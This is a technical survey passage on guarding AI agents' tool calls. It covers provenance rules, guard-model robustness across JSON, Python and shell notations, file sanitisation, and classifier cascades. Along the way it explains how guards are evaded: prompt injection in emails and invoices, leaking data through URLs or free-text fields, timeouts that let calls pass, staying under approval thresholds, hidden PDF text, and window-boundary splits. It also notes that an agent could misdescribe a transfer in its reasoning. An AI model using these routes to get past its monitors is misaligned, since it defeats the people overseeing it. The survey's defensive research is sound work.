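MAS-Guard uses a language model to check whether an action serves the user's request, but it exempts read-only tools from this check. To qualify, a tool's definition must set `readOnlyHint` to the Boolean `true`, not the string `"true"`. A missing or malformed annotation does not count, and a batch of calls is exempt only if every call in it qualifies. According to Kachuee and colleagues, the annotation comes from the trusted code that connects the tools to the agent, and the guard never infers it from a tool's name or from retrieved text. A company that connects an outside server should likewise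 keep its own list of read-only tools.

A call can be harmful even if the label is correct. A tool that only fetches web pages sends each address to the site's operator, so an agent could leak the guest's booking details by putting them in the address. A rule for such a tool has to check where the request goes.

When MAS-Guard's checks run out of time (the limit was 45 seconds in the tests), the current version cancels them, records the timeout and lets the message pass. An attacker who could slow the checks down would therefore get past them.

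### Rules about where a value came from

A list of permitted suppliers works only if somebody maintains it. An alternative is to track the origin of each value. Wang and colleagues place two systems, CaMeL and FIDES, among the defences that follow untrusted data through an agent's run. A rule of this type could read, in simplified form:

```
allow send_payment when source(recipient) in {user, supplier_register}
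```

If the agent took `SUP-0412` from an email, the guard blocks the payment whether or not the number belongs to a real supplier. The rule needs no list of suppliers, but the harness must record the source of every value, including values the agent computes from others. The rule also blocks payment of a genuine invoice that arrives by email, unless someone first enters the supplier in the register.

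Kachuee and colleagues built their own version of FIDES to compare with MAS-Guard. Their version stores untrusted tool results in a separate memory and gives the agent's planning model only a reference to each. The planning model can pass a reference to a tool as an argument, and the executor replaces the reference with the content. If the plan depends on hidden content, a second model, which has no tools, reads it, and the planning model receives only yes, no, or one of a few fixed answers. So an instruction hidden in a tool result never reaches the model that chooses the tools.

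With GPT-5.6-Terra, this reduced the attack success rate from 24.0 to 1.2 per cent on a benchmark of injections that spread between agents, and from 23.1 per cent to zero on a benchmark of privacy leaks. On ASB, the rate fell only from 44.6 per cent without a guard to 39.3 per cent. The smaller reduction is probably partly because ASB also includes attacks placed in the user's own input, which this version of FIDES does not treat as untrusted.

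With the protection in place, the agent completed 43.3 per cent of harmless tasks across all six benchmarks, down from 50.0 per cent. The drop was largest in question answering, where accuracy fell from 81.3 to 49.1 per cent. This is plausible, since an agent usually has to read a retrieved document to answer a question from it, but can copy an account number from a register into a payment without reading it. Tracking origins therefore suits payments better. The results come from a rival team's implementation, and the original developers might have configured it differently.

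### Blocking a call or sending it back

A guard that can only pass or block calls will sometimes end a task that the agent could have completed after a small correction. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard that can also give corrective feedback. When it finds a fault, such as a missing user number, it describes the fault to the agent, which may try again up to twice. If the fault remains, the guard blocks the call and alerts a person.

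The benchmark has 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance, with 81 tools. In 182 of them, the tool results contain a difficulty: injected instructions, errors, missing data, several possible matches or far too much text. Without the guard, the best of six models succeeded in 74.8 per cent of cases. The guard raised the models' scores by between 2.8 and 7.7 points, more than safety instructions in the system prompt did for any of them. With Claude Opus 4.5 in one framework, it turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and wrongly blocked 2 of the 429 scenarios that had succeeded without it. With so few errors, the true rate of wrongly blocked scenarios could plausibly be as high as 1.7 per cent.

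A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, makes all three checks in the guardrails that Naik and colleagues call rule-based, so the results support the use of corrective feedback more than fixed rules. The same model also generated the scenarios and judged the outcomes, which could favour a guard built on it, although human reviewers agreed with its judgements in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

The benchmark's classification of failures does indicate what fixed rules could contribute. In the same framework, Claude Opus 4.5's failures had the following causes:

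| Cause of failure | Share | What a fixed rule could do |
|---|---|---|
| Required call never made | 45.8% | Refuse a later call until the required one has run |
| Same call repeated | 22.3% | Count identical calls |
| Wrong tool | 15.3% | Block tools that the task does not need |
| Invalid or missing arguments | 15.4% | Detect wrong formats and missing fields, but few plausible wrong values |
| Calls in the wrong order | 1.2% | Require one call before another |

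Schema validation addresses only the fourth row. The largest group, omitted calls, is also the hardest for a guard that inspects calls, because there is nothing to inspect. Its rules can help only if the agent makes another call. For example, a rule can refuse `create_event` until the agent has run `check_conflicts`.

Feedback can also help an agent that is following an injected instruction. If the guard replies that payments above 500 euros need approval, the agent can avoid the check by sending less. The guard can safely explain a malformed date in full, but for a forbidden recipient it should return only a message that the payment is not permitted.

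### The cost of writing rules, and what they miss

One objection to fixed rules is that someone has to write them for every tool and task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that writing these by hand remains error-prone, even with Progent's tools for finding mistakes. It adds that Progent covers only tool calls, and that an injected instruction in a tool result may cause an update that loosens the policy.

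Shi and colleagues agree that writing a policy by hand for each step of every task is impractical, so they use a language model. The drop to 2.5 per cent with the first policy alone is good evidence that a model can write useful rules for ordinary tasks. Kachuee and colleagues also had a model draft their policies, using each benchmark's documentation and sample cases they kept out of the test. They caution that the owner of a real system must still review the result, because a policy can be loose enough to permit harm or strict enough to block legitimate work. The solver catches updates that loosen the policy, but whoever approves them can still make a mistake.

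Existing records can also supply the values in a rule. One of Kachuee and colleagues' benchmarks needed a separate privacy policy for every case, and a short program filled in a template from the fields marked as allowed or forbidden in that case. In the payment example, the booking record identifies the hotel, so a single rule can require the recipient to match the hotel on the booking, and nobody has to write a list for each guest.

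This also partly answers the second objection, that rules miss context. In one test of MAS-Guard, an attacker turned a request to prepare a quiz for one student into a request for every student's records. The fixed checks passed the altered request because its format and capability were valid, but a language model caught it. A fixed rule could have caught it too by limiting the tool to the student named in the task, which was information the system already had.

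Some harmful calls pass fixed rules even when every fact the rules need is available. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as a product description that persuades the agent to prefer one valid option over another. If a guest asks for any hotel under 200 euros, no rule about price or supplier will detect that a planted review influenced the choice. Free text raises a similar problem, since the payment call's `reason` field can hold 140 characters, enough to send the guest's home address to a permitted supplier without breaking any rule above. A pattern can catch a card number, but judging whether an ordinary sentence reveals too much depends on its meaning and is a task for a guard model.

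## How reliably do guard models judge structured messages?

A guard model reads a proposed tool call as text and returns a label or a score. For the hotel deposit, the harness would write out the guest's request, the history of the run, the definitions of the available tools and the proposed call, usually after instructions on what to block. The model splits this text into tokens and computes its verdict from them. It has no separate parser, so it processes brackets, quotation marks and backslashes like any other tokens, and it may not derive the same structure as the executor.

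Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, credit Llama Guard with starting this approach. Its developers took a general language model and trained it further to classify prompts and replies. To cover tool calls as well, Mou and colleagues built TS-Bench, a set of labelled single steps from agents' runs, and trained a guard called TS-Guard to judge each step before the tool runs. An action in TS-Bench has three lines (the values here are invented):

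```
Thought: The hotel has asked for a deposit, so I will pay it.
Action: send_payment
Action Input: {"recipient":"SUP-0107","amount":240,"details":{"booking_id":"R-4821"}}
```

The Thought is the agent's explanation of the step. Some guards output a single word, such as "allow" or "block". Others return a score, and the harness blocks the call if the score reaches a threshold.

Three measures describe how well a guard does:

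- True-positive rate = harmful calls blocked / all harmful calls
- False-positive rate = harmless calls blocked / all harmless calls
- Balanced accuracy = (true-positive rate + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

A guard that blocks everything catches every harmful call, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as a guard that blocks nothing.

### The same call in three notations

Agents that write code often have only one or two general tools, which run a Python program or a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). The deposit then reaches the guard as a string inside the arguments:

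```
Action: execute_python
Action Input: {"code":"send_payment(recipient='SUP-0107', amount=240, details={'booking_id':'R-4821'})"}

Action: execute_bash
Action Input: {"command":"send_payment --recipient SUP-0107 --amount 240 --details '{\"booking_id\":\"R-4821\"}'"}
```

In the shell form, the booking number is in JSON text inside a shell argument, which is itself inside a JSON string. All three versions request the same payment, so a guard should give them the same verdict.

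In *TOOLROSETTA*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested whether guards do. They took steps from TS-Bench and had a program rewrite each action in both forms, leaving the request, history and label unchanged. The program then parsed every rewritten action and compared the result with the original tool and arguments. Of 7,182 steps, 6,764 had arguments that it could rewrite, and all of these matched. The main test used 1,220 steps from AgentDojo (352 harmful) and 718 from AgentHarm (512 harmful). The harmful steps come from injected instructions in AgentDojo and from malicious user requests in AgentHarm.

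Models that run on a provider's servers don't always repeat an answer, so some verdicts change even when nothing important does. To account for this, Demirkiran and Ernstberger added two placebos. The first added a space to the end of the action. The second left the action unchanged but added the Python tool's definition to the list of tools. They counted how many verdicts flipped in the Python and shell forms, then subtracted the number that flipped under the second placebo.

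The eleven guards are ten models, one of which was also run without the user's request as a control. The table shows their results on AgentDojo, with changes in percentage points. The first five models are specialised agent guards, and the others are general-purpose models.

| Guard | False-positive rate, JSON | Change in Python form | Change in shell form | Change in true-positive rate, shell form |
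|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +5.1 | +47.1 | +34.9 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 | 0.0 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 | +6.2 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 | +6.6 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +0.8 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 34% | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
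| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.7 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

TS-Guard's false-positive rate rose from 7.8 per cent in JSON form to 29 per cent in shell form. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the rise is 17.7 to 24.2 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Of the 868 harmless steps, TS-Guard blocked 196 in shell form that it had allowed in JSON form, and allowed a few that it had blocked. It also caught more of the harmful steps, but its balanced accuracy still fell from 0.903 to 0.829. Like the shell form, the Python form puts the call inside a general tool, but it had only a quarter of the effect, so most of the change must come from the shell notation.

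The share of blocked calls that are harmless depends on how rare harmful calls are. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 calls, 100 of them harmful. At the rates measured in JSON form, TS-Guard would block about 88 harmful calls and 7,800 harmless ones, so a person reviewing the blocked calls would find about one harmful call in 90. In shell form, it would block about 95 harmful calls and 29,000 harmless ones, and the reviewer would find about one in 300.

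The effect also appeared on the other benchmarks. On AgentHarm, TS-Guard's false-positive rate rose by 12.6 points, and it dropped from fifth to last among eight guards. Its false-positive rate rose by 37.8 points on the 4,826 steps from Agent Security Bench, which Demirkiran and Ernstberger call TS-Guard's home benchmark. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the only other guard they ran on those steps, hardly changed.

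Changing the notation shifted the error rates of the two frontier models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, by at most 3.4 points. The largest shift was in Gemini's false-positive rate on AgentHarm. Nemotron's false-positive rate on AgentHarm fell by 5.8 points in shell form, while its true-positive rate stayed about the same. A guard can also be consistent across forms but inaccurate. Qwen, for example, blocked about a third of AgentDojo's harmless steps in every form.

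The evidence is strongest for TS-Guard and StepGuard, which were designed to judge single steps. AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron judge whole runs or plans, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger had to adapt the steps for them. AgentDoG blocked 63 per cent of harmless steps before any rewriting, so its result shows instability more than how it would perform in its intended role.

It is unclear why StepGuard held up. Its developers trained it on pairs of examples with the same context but different actions, which may have taught it to attend to the action itself. But Demirkiran and Ernstberger say five guards are too few to identify which property was responsible. Size alone doesn't explain it, because StepGuard has 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and TS-Guard has 7.6 billion.

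### What else influences the verdict

A guard that reads the agent's Thought may judge that explanation as well as the call. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the Thought and kept the JSON call, the guards' false-positive rates moved in different directions. On AgentDojo, Claude's rate fell by 3.2 points because the Thought had repeated the injected instruction, while AgentDoG's rose by 11.9 points and Nemotron's by 5.0.

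The control version of Gemini helps separate the two sources of information. Removing the Thought reduced the share of AgentHarm's harmful steps that Gemini caught by 4.4 percentage points when it lacked the user's request, but caused no drop when it had the request. Gemini had evidently relied on the Thought for information about what the user wanted. Relying on the Thought is risky because the supervised agent writes it, and an agent that has followed an injected instruction could describe a transfer to a stranger as a hotel deposit. However, the experiment did not test deceptive explanations, and the control covers only one model.

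Demirkiran and Ernstberger also had Gemini turn each call into an ordinary sentence containing every argument value. The guards that accept free text changed least under this form, with flip rates within 3 points of the placebo. The four specialised guards other than TS-Guard fill in their prompts from a record with a tool name and arguments, so they rejected the sentences before the model ran and returned no verdict.

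### Restoring the original call

Putting a parser in front of the guard removes the effect for these Python and shell forms. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's forty-line parser reads `send_payment --recipient SUP-0107 --amount 240`, recovers the tool and its arguments, and writes them out in the original JSON form. The guard then receives the same text it would have received without the rewriting, so it gives the same verdict, apart from any randomness in the model.

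This follows from how the test was built. The program that rewrote the calls used one fixed style for each form, and it kept only actions that another program could convert back. An agent can write code with no such counterpart:

```
for supplier in find_suppliers(latest_email()):
    send_payment(recipient=supplier, amount=240)
```

The recipients and the number of payments depend on an email that the program reads when it runs, so no parser can fill in the `recipient` field from the code alone. Running the program in a test environment would give one answer, but the inbox may change before the real run. In general, no algorithm can work out what every possible program will do.

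A guard could still convert commands that contain a single known tool and fixed values, and block everything else or send it to a person. Another design puts the check inside `send_payment`, so the harness consults the guard when the code calls the tool and all the values are known. This works only for actions that pass through such a tool, so a command that deletes files directly would need its own control.

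Demirkiran and Ernstberger note that the shell form preserves values but not their types. A value written as `240` could originally have been a number or a string, so the parser has to look up its type in the tool's schema.

### Does skill with structured data make a better guard?

The ToolRosetta results make it plausible that some guards have more trouble reading notation than recognising harm. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had already reported a link between guards' accuracy and their skill with structured data, based on tests of 13 general models and 7 specialised guards on more than 1,000 records of agents' runs.

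The researchers started with runs in which a model had completed its task correctly, then used code to insert, replace or delete parts of the JSON. For example, they added an API key (a secret code that grants access to a service) to a call that fetches the weather. Each record ends at the altered step, which the guard has to judge before the call runs. The twelve kinds of fault include prompt injection, leaked personal data, invented arguments and misleading tool descriptions.

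Guards did poorly when they could answer only "safe" or "unsafe". The best balanced accuracy was about 59 per cent without definitions of the faults and 63 per cent with them, where 50 per cent is chance. Many general models flagged almost everything, and Qwen3-1.7B flagged every harmless run when it had no definitions. The open specialised guards mostly made the opposite mistake and, without definitions, flagged fewer than one in five of the harmful runs. When the guards had to choose among four broad kinds of fault and "harmless", the best result, from Qwen3-14B, rose to about 84 per cent. So the way a developer asks for the verdict can matter more than the choice of model.

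Chen and colleagues then compared the guards' scores with the same models' scores on other benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| Other benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with TraceSafe |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, data-to-text part | Detecting claims that structured data do not support | 0.80 (0.79 in the abstract) |
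| LiveCodeBench | Writing code | 0.63 |
| StrongREJECT | Resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training | 0.05 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that handling structure is the main bottleneck, because a model must parse nested JSON before it can reason about intent. The correlation is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. In the data-to-text benchmark, models must find statements that the data don't support, and detecting several of TraceSafe's faults, such as invented argument values, takes much the same judgement. A model could therefore do well on both because it checks facts carefully. Many of the faults also came from editing JSON fields, which favours models that notice irregular structure.

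The number of models is also small. If the correlations are based on the 13 general models, the 95 per cent interval is about 0.45 to 0.94 for the first correlation and about −0.5 to 0.6 for the last. The data would then be compatible with a moderate link between guard accuracy and resistance to jailbreaks.

They also conclude that general models consistently outperform specialised guards, but in the test without definitions, the guard based on Llama 3 had a higher balanced accuracy than most of the general models. Some published averages also look wrong. One model scored above 98 per cent on each of the twelve kinds of fault, but its average for harmful runs is given as 92 per cent. Including its very low score on harmless runs would explain the difference. Correcting the calculation hardly changes the best results above, but small differences between models may not be meaningful.

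Unlike TraceSafe, ToolRosetta includes an experiment that changes only the format. It confirms that format alone can change a guard's errors. But Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not measure guards' skill with structured data, so the experiment doesn't show that this skill protects a guard from the effect.

### Training a guard on several kinds of input

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested a broader kind of transfer. They call the form in which a guard sees a case an interface, such as a single prompt, a conversation or a log of an agent's tool calls. They took guards trained for one interface and ran them on three benchmarks. ATBench contains long agent logs, while PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench require a guard to apply a written policy supplied with the case.

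They report F1, which is 2PR / (P + R), where R is the true-positive rate and P is precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful. The scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Guard | Trained mainly for | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompts and replies | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Prompts and replies | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
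| AgentDoG 4B | Agent logs | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | Written policies | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | General use | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | Several interfaces | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

PolicyGuard had the best score on PolicyGuardBench and the worst on ATBench's agent logs. So a company that adds agents to a chat service can't assume its existing guard will work on the agents' tool calls.

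To build UniGuard, Pham and colleagues took 1,000 cases from public datasets and presented each one in up to five forms: a prompt, a reply, a conversation, an agent log and a log of several agents. They trained Qwen3Guard 0.6B on these with three goals. It had to classify each version correctly, give versions of the same case similar internal representations, and report a confidence that matched its reliability. For the third goal, they estimated the reliability of a verdict from the average probability that the model gave the correct label on the other versions of the case:

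r = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) / m

Training penalised the model more heavily for confidence well above r than for confidence that was too low. This difference reflects how companies use guards. A harness may block or pass a call automatically when the guard is confident and send uncertain cases to a person, so no one reviews the guard's confident mistakes.

Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, calculated within groups of cases with similar confidence and weighted by group size. On the three benchmarks, the original Qwen3Guard had errors between 39.5 and 49.2 points, and UniGuard had errors between 5.9 and 10.0. Training without the second goal reduced UniGuard's F1 by an average of 20.5 points. Training without the third barely changed F1 but raised calibration error by 18.5 to 28.1 points.

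These figures are good evidence that varied training can help a small guard, but weaker evidence about the effect of format, because the three benchmarks differ in their cases and in what they count as harmful. PolicyGuard might do badly on ATBench because the log format is unfamiliar or because PolicyGuard was trained to detect different violations. ToolRosetta avoids this ambiguity by keeping each case the same. UniGuard's training examples are partly synthetic, and Pham and colleagues do not claim that it will handle new tools or new kinds of harm.

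### Speed and the length of the message

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that Uber uses in production. The guard checks the user's messages to an agent and the agent's final replies against lists of permitted and forbidden purposes. It doesn't inspect the tool calls in between, which the paper leaves to future work.

Three choices keep it fast. The model writes only one token, "allow" or "block", so almost all the work lies in reading the input. About 93 per cent of the input tokens are instructions and policy that stay the same from one request to the next, and the server stores the result of processing them. Finally, the system limits the whole input to 4,096 tokens. On one accelerator, a chip for running such models, the times were:

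| Share of calls completed within the time | At 5 to 50 requests a second |
|---|---|
| 50% | 19 to 25 milliseconds |
| 90% | 57 to 61 milliseconds |
| 99% | 77 to 104 milliseconds |

These times exclude the network and the rest of the application. They might be higher for tool calls, because those come with a long history and with tool definitions that vary between tasks, so the server can reuse less. Even at 25 milliseconds each, checking twenty tool calls one after another would add half a second to a task.

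Speed also influenced Uber's choice of model. In one comparison, the model it deployed approved 15 per cent of generic adversarial requests, while a slower model approved 7 per cent. The slower model had a median response time of 150 milliseconds, compared with 95 for the deployed model before further optimisation, and it blocked more legitimate requests.

In a sample of 23,738 production prompts, 2.1 per cent exceeded the 4,096-token limit, and the system rejected them before the model ran. Agent logs are often longer. TraceSafe includes runs of 22,000 characters, or roughly 5,500 tokens at four characters per token, and escaping embedded documents adds more. Cutting off the end of such a message would give an attacker an obvious place to hide an instruction. The harness can instead reject the message or split it into several windows, a method a later section examines.

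### What mathematics says about transformers and brackets

Most guard models are transformers, which are networks built around self-attention. For each token, self-attention computes a weighted average of information from other tokens. Theorists have studied whether transformers can match nested brackets of several types, which parsers do with a stack.

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that a self-attention network cannot model unlimited nesting unless the number or size of its parameters grows with input length. The proof covers hard attention, in which each token takes information only from the highest-scoring position, and soft attention, the weighted average that practical models use.

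For soft attention, the central idea is that one bracket has less and less influence as the text grows. Each of the n positions receives a score s, and its weight is e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all positions. If every score lies between −B and B, the numerator is at most e^B and the sum is at least n·e^(−B), so no weight can exceed

e^(2B) / n.

Changing one bracket therefore changes the average by an amount proportional to 1/n. Yet that bracket can make a valid text invalid, however long the text is. If the network has a fixed number of layers and all its values are bounded, its outputs for the valid and invalid versions of a long text are almost the same.

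A depth limit makes the problem solvable for self-attention networks, as it did for finite-state machines. Yao and colleagues, in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021), proved that a network with hard attention and D + 1 layers can recognise brackets nested up to depth D. At the common limit of 64, this construction needs 65 layers. They also showed that two layers of soft attention are enough to generate such texts, that is, to predict which brackets may come next at each point. In their experiments, trained networks reached nearly perfect accuracy on inputs longer than those in training.

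Later work also weakened Hahn's result for unlimited nesting. According to *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024), the limit applies when a small change in the input can cause only a proportionately small change in the output. Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network, can break this condition because it can enlarge a difference by a factor that grows with n, which offsets the 1/n above. The paper also describes a two-layer network that can generate brackets nested to any depth, provided its position codes include the length of the text.

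Training results are encouraging but mixed. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (2020) found that self-attention networks with a special token at the start of the text did better than LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time, except on longer texts with two types of bracket. The start token seemed to mark an empty stack. The networks' attention often pointed to the correct earlier bracket, but the 2024 review cites later research that found such patterns don't reliably show what a network computes.

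None of these theorems predicts a guard's false-positive rate. A proof that suitable parameters exist doesn't show that training will find them, and a network that matches brackets perfectly may still misjudge a payment. Hahn's limit also doesn't explain the errors in ToolRosetta well. It concerns texts of unlimited length and nesting, whereas TS-Guard changed its verdicts when the same content appeared as short shell commands instead of JSON. Llama and Qwen are transformers too, yet the shell form barely affected their error rates. Unfamiliarity with shell commands is a more likely cause, but nobody has tested this by retraining TS-Guard on them.

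## How are nested documents and multi-part messages taken apart and checked?

A guard model can judge only the text it receives. When a tool returns an email with an archive attached, other software has to open the archive and extract the text first. Suppose the hotel sends the agent a short letter with a file named `documents.zip`, which contains a PDF invoice. A filter can handle the email with a procedure that calls itself for every part it finds:

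```
budget = 20,000,000 bytes and 100 parts       shared by the whole message

check(item, layer):
    charge the item's bytes and one part to the budget
    if the budget is used up or layer > 6:    reject
    type = identify(item)                     from the bytes, not the name
    if type is unclear or not permitted:      reject
    inner = check(part, layer + 1)            for each part inside the item
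    text, active = extract(item)
    if the rules or the guard forbid text:    reject
    return a new file built from text and inner, without active
```

Active content is anything in a file that a program runs or fetches when someone opens the file, such as a macro, script or link to a remote image.

The filter has to identify a file's type from its bytes because the sender chooses the name and the label. Many formats start with fixed characters, such as `%PDF` for a PDF, but checking these isn't enough because a file can be valid as more than one type. For example, programs that open ZIP archives look for the list of contents near the end of the file, so one file can begin as an image and end as an archive. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) is about such files. To detect them, the filter should parse the whole file as the type it appears to be and reject it if any bytes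 are left over.

All parts share one limit, as the layers of embedded text do, because otherwise the total allowed would grow with every part. If every part could use 20 megabytes and hold ten more parts, the thousand parts three layers down could take up 20 gigabytes. Compressed parts can also expand enormously. The usual ZIP method can shrink repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a one-megabyte archive may expand to a gigabyte. The sender can falsify the size stated in the archive, so the filter should count each byte against the limit as the decompressor produces it, and stop in the middle of a file if necessary.

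For the hotel's email, the procedure could run as follows (the sizes are invented):

| Layer | Item | What the filter does | Bytes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email | Splits it into letter and attachment | 19,360,000 |
| 2 | Letter | Checks the text | 19,358,000 |
| 2 | Archive | Decodes the base64 and finds one file | 18,908,000 |
| 3 | PDF invoice | Decompresses it and confirms the type | 18,388,000 |
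| 4 | Pages and a script inside the PDF | Checks the text and drops the script | 16,988,000 |

The filter then writes a new PDF without the script, puts it in a new archive and attaches the archive to a new email. If the original archive had a password, the filter could not read the invoice and would have to fail closed. It could still deliver the letter with a notice that it had withheld a file, so that neither the agent nor the guest would assume the hotel forgot the invoice.

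### Rebuilding the file

Security firms call this last step content disarm and reconstruction (CDR). A CDR tool takes a file apart and builds a new one from only the components on an approved list, without trying to recognise malicious code. It can therefore remove a new kind of attack, as long as the attack depends on a component that the tool drops. An approved list is safer than a list of forbidden components because a gap in it removes a harmless feature instead of letting an attack through.

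The strictest tools flatten every document into plain pages, so a spreadsheet keeps its figures but loses its formulas. Others keep the file type but remove macros and scripts, so an order form that relies on them can't calculate its total. The most permissive also try to keep approved active content, so the user has to trust whoever approved it. Rebuilding a file also invalidates any digital signature on it, so a company that may need to prove who sent an invoice has to store the original somewhere the AI agent can't reach.

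There is little independent evidence of how well CDR works. The study of polyglot files presented ImSan, a tool that writes a new image without any extra content before, after or inside the picture data. ImSan handles 21 image formats, but the study left commercial CDR tools and ways to bypass them to later work. *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of RTF Files a Zero File Trust Methodology* notes that the literature stresses CDR's importance but does not discuss its effectiveness and drawbacks in detail. It measures the prevention rate and the visual quality of the rebuilt documents, though for its own tool.

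CDR also doesn't remove the main danger for an agent. An instruction in the invoice to forward the guest's other reservations is ordinary text, so it will be in the rebuilt PDF, and a rule or a guard model still has to check it.

### One extraction for the filter and the model

A PDF can contain text that nobody sees on the page. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes a job applicant who adds an instruction to a CV to make a model rank it first, in a font so small that a human reader is unlikely to notice. If a filter inspects a picture of each page but the model receives the embedded text, the filter can miss the instruction. The reverse can happen with a scanned invoice, which may have no embedded text. A filter that reads only text then finds nothing, while a model that accepts images can read the whole page.

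Two programs may also extract different words from the same visible page. *RaV-IDP* (2026) reports the character error rate of its text extraction, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and changes needed to correct the text, divided by the length of the correct text. The average was 0.52 on 100 degraded scans of forms and 0.05 on 25 scientific papers in native PDF format, where the median was below 0.01. At an error rate of one half, a filter and a model that each ran their own extraction could end up with very different texts. The error rate would probably be lower on a clean scan of an invoice.

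The harness can avoid this by extracting the text once, checking it and giving the model exactly the string that passed, much as a guard and an executor can share one parse. It must make any changes, such as shortening or translating the invoice, before the check; otherwise the model receives unchecked text. Sending the PDF to the model's provider causes the same problem, because the provider's software extracts the text again. Many emails also contain both plain-text and HTML versions of the message, which can differ. The filter should pass on only the version it checked.

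### Meaning that depends on several parts

Suppose the letter asks the reader to "complete the steps on page 2 of the attachment", and page 2 of the invoice lists a payment to `SUP-0412`. A filter that checks the letter and the invoice separately finds a polite letter and an ordinary payment line. A guard must read both to detect that the email is directing the agent to pay somebody, and it also needs the guest's request to determine whether the guest wanted that.

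| Scope of the check | What the guard reads at once | What it could notice here | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part | The letter, or one page | A forbidden supplier number | Many verdicts, each of which may be wrong |
| Message | Letter and invoice | The letter directs the reader to the payment | Longer input |
| Exchange | Request, history, email and reply | The guest never asked for a payment | The history grows with every step |

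Checking parts separately also adds up false alarms. If a guard wrongly blocks a share f of harmless parts, and its errors are independent, the chance that it blocks a harmless message with n parts is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f at 0.1 per cent and 50 parts, that comes to 4.9 per cent. Reading the whole exchange instead takes more computing. If each of twenty steps adds 1,000 tokens, a guard that rereads from the beginning at every step reads 210,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 if it reads each step once.

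*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the computation needed to check whole exchanges. Its earlier system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply, and neither could recognise harm that was apparent only from the two together. Anthropic replaced them with an exchange classifier, which first assesses the prompt and then reads the reply in the context of the prompt. This increased the computation the safeguards required by 50 per cent.

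Anthropic then put a smaller classifier, which uses about a third as much compute, in front of the larger one. It checks every exchange and sends about 10 per cent of them to the larger classifier. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute for each exchange, the pair uses 1/3 + 0.1, or 0.43 units, on average. The first stage accounts for 77 per cent of that, so reducing its compute saves the most.

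The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already produces while writing its reply. The probe adds almost no computation and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

| System | Computing cost, earlier system = 100 | Share of real traffic refused |
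|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, or 50 in every 100,000 requests, is an upper limit on the rate of mistaken refusals, because Cunningham and colleagues do not separate these from justified ones. They emphasise the improvement on the 0.38 per cent reported for the first version of the system, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent, a fairer baseline. The system that uses the least compute also refuses slightly more than the exchange classifier alone. The probe by itself flagged more harmless scientific requests.

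A company that rents a model through an API normally can't read the model's internal activations, so it can't add a probe, but it can still put a small guard model in front of a larger guard model. Anthropic's classifiers look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many guard models do less well at the different task of judging whether a guest wanted to pay an invoice.

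### Overlapping windows

A long invoice or log may exceed a guard's input limit. The harness can then divide the text into windows and have the guard check each one. If the windows do not overlap, a boundary can split a harmful sentence so that neither window contains all of it.

Take windows of 1,000 tokens that overlap by 200. A new window starts every 800 tokens:

```
window 1:  tokens    1 to 1,000
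window 2:  tokens  801 to 1,800
window 3:  tokens 1,601 to 2,600
```

Any passage of up to 200 tokens fits entirely within at least one window. If the last window that begins at or before the start of the passage begins at token a, the passage starts no later than a + 799, because the next window begins at a + 800. A 200-token passage therefore ends no later than a + 998, and the window runs to a + 999. A 201-token passage also always fits, but a 202-token passage may not. If it starts at token 800, it ends at token 1,001, so window 1 misses its last token and window 2 misses its first.

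Because the windows overlap, a guard that checks a 10,000-token text in 13 windows reads 12,400 tokens. Each window can also raise a false alarm, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per window becomes about 1.3 per cent for the whole text.

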